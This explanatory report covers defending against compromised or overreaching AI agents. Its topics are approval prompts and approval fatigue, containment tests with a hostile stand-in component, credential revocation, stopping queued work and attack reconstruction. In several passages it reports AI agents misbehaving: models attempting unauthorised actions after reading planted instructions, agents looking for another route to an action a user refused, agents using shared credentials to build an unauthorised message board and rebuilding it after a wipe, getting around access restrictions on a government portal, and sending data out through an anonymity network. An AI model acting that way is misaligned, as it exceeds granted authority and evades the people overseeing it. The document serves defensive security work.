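In a study of 16 people, 13 said beforehand that they used "always allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and "always allow" for the whole tool in 13.3% with an ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. Participants therefore accepted narrower permissions when offered them, but these results don't show that they refused harmful actions more often.

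ConLeash assumes that MCP servers are not malicious, which is a serious limitation if a component may be compromised. The model relies partly on a server's description of its tools, which an attacker who controlled the server could falsify. Labelling each call took an average of 4.69 seconds, although storing labels in advance could remove most of the delay. ConLeash cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", so an approval can outlast the task. It also ranks the public internet as broader than the company's internal network, so permission to write to any outside address covers internal ones unless the user limits it to particular addresses.

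### More prompts or fewer

Prompting a person before every action gives each approval the narrowest possible scope and gives the person a chance to stop a mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which this approach worked best. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

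| Who decided | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked | Prompts for excess actions that users approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed risky actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules the user wrote in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The users who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Their rules reduced the number of prompts, but did not reliably reduce the total time they spent once Yan included the time to write the rules.

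The approval rate is high partly because people who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to those more willing to share. That can't explain the lower share of actions blocked overall, which counts everyone. Yan's classification also matters, because most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that call, approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. Some participants joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the model-review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

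Even so, people who saw a prompt for every action approved two in five of the excess actions in a session with only 18 prompts, and developers may see hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they are more willing to question a description of the work than a single command.

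Anthropic also tested how closely people pay attention to approval prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one approval prompt per tester with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

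Anthropic presented these figures while justifying a change to its own product, making auto mode the default for many users from August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment. The decline within sessions is stronger evidence, because the same kind of tester in the same setting did worse after seeing more prompts.

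Fatigue also leads people to grant broad permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered everything an interpreter such as Python could run, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. While active, auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules because they could let commands skip its check.

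Prompts can fail even when the user is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

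Product designers should therefore be careful about what they infer from repeated approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, not growing trust. Experienced users also don't necessarily stop supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is going wrong, but it is too slow to prevent an action that takes seconds, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

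A sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and networks, can remove many approval prompts without widening what the agent can do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code automatically approved actions inside a sandbox. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has set it up correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

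The evidence favours a few informative prompts over a prompt for every action, but it doesn't support replacing permissions with a model's judgement. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than tired testers did, yet in the ConLeash comparison an earlier version missed 285 of the 291 calls that went beyond the user's previous consent. A company can use a model's check as an extra filter behind fixed limits. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions.

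### Which actions need a person

A fixed policy should refuse anything the task never requires, and allow actions that are easy to undo and stay within the task. A person should decide the rest, provided the approval prompt can give them enough information to judge. If it can't, the action should run in a sandbox or not at all.

For the purchasing agent, whose task is to pay invoice 0317, the rule gives these results:

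| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Allow automatically | The task needs it, and it changes nothing |
| Pay $50,000 | Refuse automatically | The invoice is for $1,200 |
| Run a script attached to the invoice | Refuse, or run in a sandbox | A person can't judge hidden code from a short command |
| Pay $1,200 to the account on file | Ask a person | The company may not be able to recover the money |
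| Pay $1,200 to a new account | Ask a person, who calls the supplier first | An attacker may have supplied the account number |

A company with 200 invoices a day can't expect an employee to read 200 separate prompts carefully. It could ask the employee to approve a batch instead, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top. The approval record must still list every payment, so that the agent can't add one after the employee approves the batch.

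A refusal also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. That helps if the user objected only to the method, but if they objected to the action itself, such as a payment, the agent may try to complete it through another tool. The prompt should let the user refuse either the method or the whole action, and the policy should then block every route to what they refused.

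### What the prompt must show and the record must bind

The prompt has to be short enough to read, while the stored record has to be complete enough for a program to check. For the payment of invoice 0317, they would contain the following:

| Detail | What the prompt must show | What the record must bind |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The bookkeeper and the purchasing agent | Their verified identities and the tool server in use |
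| Action | "Pay $1,200" | The operation and every argument, including any that the screen shortens |
| Object | Invoice 0317 and the supplier's name | The invoice's identifier and version |
| Destination | The end of the account number, and whether the account is new | The full account number |
| Place | The live payment system | The exact service, and the machine and folder if a command will run |
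| Code, if any | What it will change | Fingerprints of the program and the script |
| Consequence | That the company may not be able to recover the money | The facts behind the decision, such as the invoice being unpaid |
| Limits | "Once, within the next 10 minutes" | The approver, the expiry time and an identifier that works only once |

The agent should not write the description of the payment shown in the approval prompt, because an attacker who has manipulated the agent can make a harmful payment sound routine.

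If someone changes the supplier's account while the prompt is open, the payment service should refuse the payment even if the bookkeeper approves it. The product should then show her a new prompt with the old and new account numbers.

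## Testing containment and withdrawing access

Narrow permissions, request checks and bound approvals can each work alone and still leave gaps between them. A security team can look for those gaps by taking over one component in a copy of the system that holds only dummy data. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a strict standard for judging the result: an attacker who controls everything the model writes should still be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to the agent.

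### An acceptance test with a hostile stand-in

An acceptance test is one that a system must pass before a company uses it. This one measures how far an attacker could get starting from any component, whereas the two-account test finds faults in a single tool server. The tester first lists the operations and objects that each component needs for the task. Any other request is out of task.

1. Replace one component with a stand-in, a harmless program with the same credentials and network connections. Dummy services record payments and emails without sending them.
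2. Have the stand-in send a prepared list of out-of-task requests, both through the agent and directly to each tool server.
3. Check the dummy services for changes, and check that the logs name the stand-in as the source of each request.
4. Have the stand-in repeat one permitted request every five seconds. Withdraw its access and record when the last request takes effect.
5. Put the original component back and run a set of ordinary tasks.
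6. Repeat the test with the next component.

In a test of the purchasing agent, the PDF plugin's stand-in might try to read a second contract, pay invoice 0317 to a different account, or use a contract-store token at the payment server. The tester should use a fixed tool call to test the route through the agent so that, as in the two-account test, the result doesn't depend on the model's choices. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test in which 27 models read planted instructions. The share of trials in which a model attempted an unauthorised action ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

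### Four measures and a worked example

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Out-of-task requests refused ÷ out-of-task requests sent | A long list of easy requests raises it |
| Objects reached | Number of different objects outside the task that the stand-in read or changed | It counts a lunch menu the same as a payroll file |
| Revocation time | Time of the last accepted action − time of withdrawal | It can be too low by up to the interval between requests |
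| Task completion | Ordinary tasks completed ÷ ordinary tasks attempted | Simple tasks can hide refusals of unusual but legitimate work |

A request counts as accepted if it read or changed anything, even if the server returned an error. The revocation time measures the stale window, so the company can use it to estimate how much an attacker could take.

Suppose the company compares two controls, a gateway in front of its tool servers and a check inside each server. The stand-in sends 60 out-of-task requests, 45 through the agent and 15 directly to the servers. The company sets the pass marks before the test. The results are invented.

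| Measure | Pass mark | Gateway | Check in each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Objects reached | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Revocation time | 10 seconds or less | Requests still worked after 30 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Task completion | At least 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The gateway refused every request that passed through it, but all 15 requests sent directly to the servers succeeded. Withdrawing the plugin's access did not stop the direct requests, because the servers never checked who was calling. The company could block the direct route and test the gateway again. If it had measured only task completion, it would have chosen the gateway with that route still open.

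If 60 requests are refused, the next one could still succeed. When n independent, randomly chosen requests all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 5% for 60 requests. Attackers don't choose requests at random, so varying the test requests is more useful than adding similar ones.

### Eight requirements as a checklist

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from their standard. The tests below apply them to the purchasing agent.

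| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Traceable delegation | Cryptographic evidence links each agent's authority to a person's grant | Trace a sub-agent's payment back to the bookkeeper |
| R2. Narrowing | Each handover can only reduce authority | Have an agent with read-only access ask a sub-agent to pay |
| R3. Bound credentials | A token works only for the program that received it | Copy a token to another machine and use it there |
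| R4. Short lifetimes | Credentials expire soon after issue | Use a token after its expiry time |
| R5. Rotation | The system replaces keys and secrets automatically | Use the previous key after a rotation |
| R6. Revocation | A withdrawal promptly reaches every enforcement point | Measure the revocation time at each one |
| R7. Audit | The log covers every privileged action and reveals tampering | Alter an entry in a copy of the log, then verify the log |
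| R8. Decisions outside the model | A separate program decides what to allow | Submit a tool call that falsely claims the user approved it |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the most important of the eight requirements. A system could meet all eight by refusing every request, so a company that uses them as an acceptance test also needs to measure task completion. An agent that meets all eight could still misuse the authority it has.

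### What the study found in existing systems

Dantuluri and Sundi assessed three agent frameworks and MCP against four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that widens the agent's access, and a compromised sub-agent. They ran a real workflow in LangGraph, LangChain's library for multi-step agents, using a script in place of the model. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 authorisation specification.

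By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements and prevented none of the attacks. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own controls. MCP did somewhat better because of its short-lived tokens and audience restriction, but it doesn't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. The study's tables contradict each other on MCP's coverage of rotation, revocation and audit, so an assessor should check the specification for these.

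The specification also can't show what companies have deployed. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. In that study's tests of 119 servers that used OAuth, every server had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built an authorisation broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated company. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its task, an average of 1.5. The design guaranteed both results, because the broad token covered everything and the broker's token covered only the task. The comparison still illustrates why narrow delegation matters more as a company grows, since adding tools extends the reach of the broad token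 but not the narrow one.

The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design. As with other bound tokens, a stolen token still worked if the attacker could present the victim's workload identity, the cryptographic proof of which program is calling. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They have not released the broker or tested it with a live model.

### Three frameworks that do not check values

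Shah and Kathrotia cite Mellafe Zuvic's audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research on access control. The audit covers the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use Stripe's payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are authorised.

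LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's, so it passes this check. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit limits the permitted actions, and the company's API key limits them further, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

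Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a dummy payment service. LangChain executed a fixed tool call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. The same call was blocked by ScopeGate, a program that checks each value against a list the company maintains outside the model's control. The audit did not cover Stripe's own remote server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gaps as design choices that leave authorisation to developers, not as vulnerabilities in the frameworks.

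ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared list and all 29 that a language model devised while learning from earlier refusals. An early version had accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because it checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. The calls a stand-in tries should therefore include malformed values as well as forbidden ones.

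The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is weaker. ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls in the main test, but by the same formula as before, that result is compatible with a false refusal rate of up to about 26%.

### The order of work after a compromise

After a compromise, the security team has to withdraw access while an attacker may still be using it. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends testing in advance how to halt an agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queued actions. *SoK*, a survey of agents' attack surface, adds that the team should freeze queues, take snapshots of sandboxes and preserve logs, because shutting everything down can destroy evidence.

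| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new actions | The agent pauses, but a tool call already running continues | An outside service records a change after the stop |
| 2. Revoke tokens at their issuer | A refresh token or a sub-agent's token remains valid | The issuer's log shows new tokens, or a sub-agent's calls still succeed |
| 3. Clear cached decisions | One gateway never receives the notice | The old token fails at some gateways and works at others |
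| 4. End sub-agents and queued work | Another service has already accepted a job | A change appears after every known agent has stopped |
| 5. Rotate secrets | Someone creates a new key but leaves the old one active | The old key still works |
| 6. Reconstruct the actions | The logs omit what the agent read or who approved the action | Investigators find a change they can't trace to a cause |

The order matters because a server could refill a cleared cache from a token that is still valid, and an attacker who still has access could read a replacement secret. If the attacker may have copied a token, the team should revoke the token and stop the agent at the same time, because stopping the agent doesn't disable the copy.

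### Stopping actions and the agents they affected

The stop controls in an agent framework may not stop every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts of six frameworks with small scripted programs, and found that none reliably prevented further effects. Five of the frameworks could pause for approval before an action. In all five, if an agent started two actions together and one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the pause. In live tests designed to expose the fault, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear.

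Cancellation had a similar weakness, because a tool could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The team should therefore block actions at an enforcement point outside the framework. Khan built one, called SoundGate, which blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. SoundGate works only if every action has to pass through it.

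The team also has to decide which agents to stop. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, blocking the planner's output still let 13 wrong lamp commands through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device prevented those commands but also stopped 10 commands from an agent that had never used the schedule.

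Airlock records which agent reads which output and stops only the agents that the bad data has reached. It prevented all 13 wrong commands and kept the 10 good ones. Shutting down the assistant did equally well in this case, but after an earlier alert Airlock preserved nine correct answers to users, while a shutdown preserved none. Airlock depends on complete records of what passes between agents, and its designers don't claim that it stops an attacker who deliberately evades the recording.

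### Confirming that a revocation arrived

The team may see a revocation marked as successful while some servers still accept the old permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sending service queues a notice.
- C2: a receiving service acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiver stores it.
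- C4: every gateway that might accept the permission installs the refusal and confirms it.
- C5: no forbidden change takes effect during a set observation period.

For a permission e, an observation period W and the set of gateways G(e), the revocation is complete only if:

C0(e) ∧ ∀g ∈ G(e): C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every". Stages C1 to C3 show progress, but they look the same whether or not the last gateway received the notice.

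Liu and colleagues tested revocation on 16 cloud machines, with two receivers that each passed revocation notices to four gateways. They cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 of the test's 225 calls that were sent to them. Each of those calls changed a file or a database. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the share allowed, about half, doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice.

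Another test used a live agent that could react to refusals. When the revocation reached the agent's gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls and changed data 145 times. A security team should therefore keep a list of its gateways, collect a confirmation from each one, and check the protected data separately, though the result covers only the gateways on the list.

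### Sub-agents and queued work

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's work can continue after cancellation appears to have succeeded. A controller receives a cancellation message, revokes the original token and detects that the agent's process has exited. But a queue has already accepted a job from the agent, and a remote worker can still complete it using an earlier reservation.

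The proposed remedy adds a fence, which is a rule that makes the service responsible for the final change refuse any work that depends on the withdrawn grant. In tests, the service accepted a late change in both runs that used cancellation alone and in a run that only stopped new authority from being issued. It refused the change in both runs that added a fence. The tests used a few scripted cases on one system, with no real outside service, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how well it works across several companies.

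Ending every sub-agent can also destroy legitimate work. A shared worker may be handling one job for the compromised agent and another for a different user. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only if the system switches it to the other user's current permission. They also distinguish work that has definitely ended from work whose status nobody can confirm. If a service doesn't respond, the team should assume its jobs may still be running.

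Containment also has to account for replacement agents, which can recreate what earlier agents wrote after it has been deleted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test used shared credentials for a software repository to build an unauthorised message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days.

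An old run can also influence a new one through the server that runs the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the server's cache of an abandoned run changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

### Rotating secrets

The team should replace every secret the component can access. For each, it should create a new secret, move legitimate programs to it, disable the old one, and then try the old one to check that an attacker who copied it can no longer use it. If legitimate tasks fail after the change, a program is probably still using the old secret.

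Research gives little guidance on recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classifies only 2 of the 452 safeguards it found as recovery measures. It notes that compromised data can persist in an agent's memory or spread when someone copies it into another workflow. New credentials won't remove a malicious instruction, so the team should inspect stored memories and installed plugins before restarting the agent.

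### Reconstructing the attack

Investigators need to know what the agent did, what allowed it and what led it to act. Goli recommends keeping the following for each important action:

- the agent's identity and its human owner
- the permissions in force at the time
- the authorisation decision, with the policy version and any human approval
- the documents and messages the agent had read

Shah and Kathrotia compared logging methods on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as a replayed approval or a user's constraint missing from a summary. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records of everything that moved between the agent's context, memory and tools revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. When the records didn't link each piece of data to its source, investigators could identify the step that caused the fault in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. They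 designed both the records and the faults, so results against an unfamiliar attack would probably be worse.

Like the delegation record, the log must be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Shah and Kathrotia also include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain. The chain doesn't reveal actions that the system never recorded, such as direct use of a stolen token. The team can look for such actions by comparing its records with the logs of the email, storage and payment services.

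Slow detection makes it harder to contain an agent and withdraw its access. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency affected, did not hear about it until 10 September. When an agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute began sending data out through an anonymity network, the institute's monitoring detected it, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

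Once investigators have reconstructed the attacker's requests, they can add them to the stand-in's list and repeat the acceptance test before returning the agent to service.
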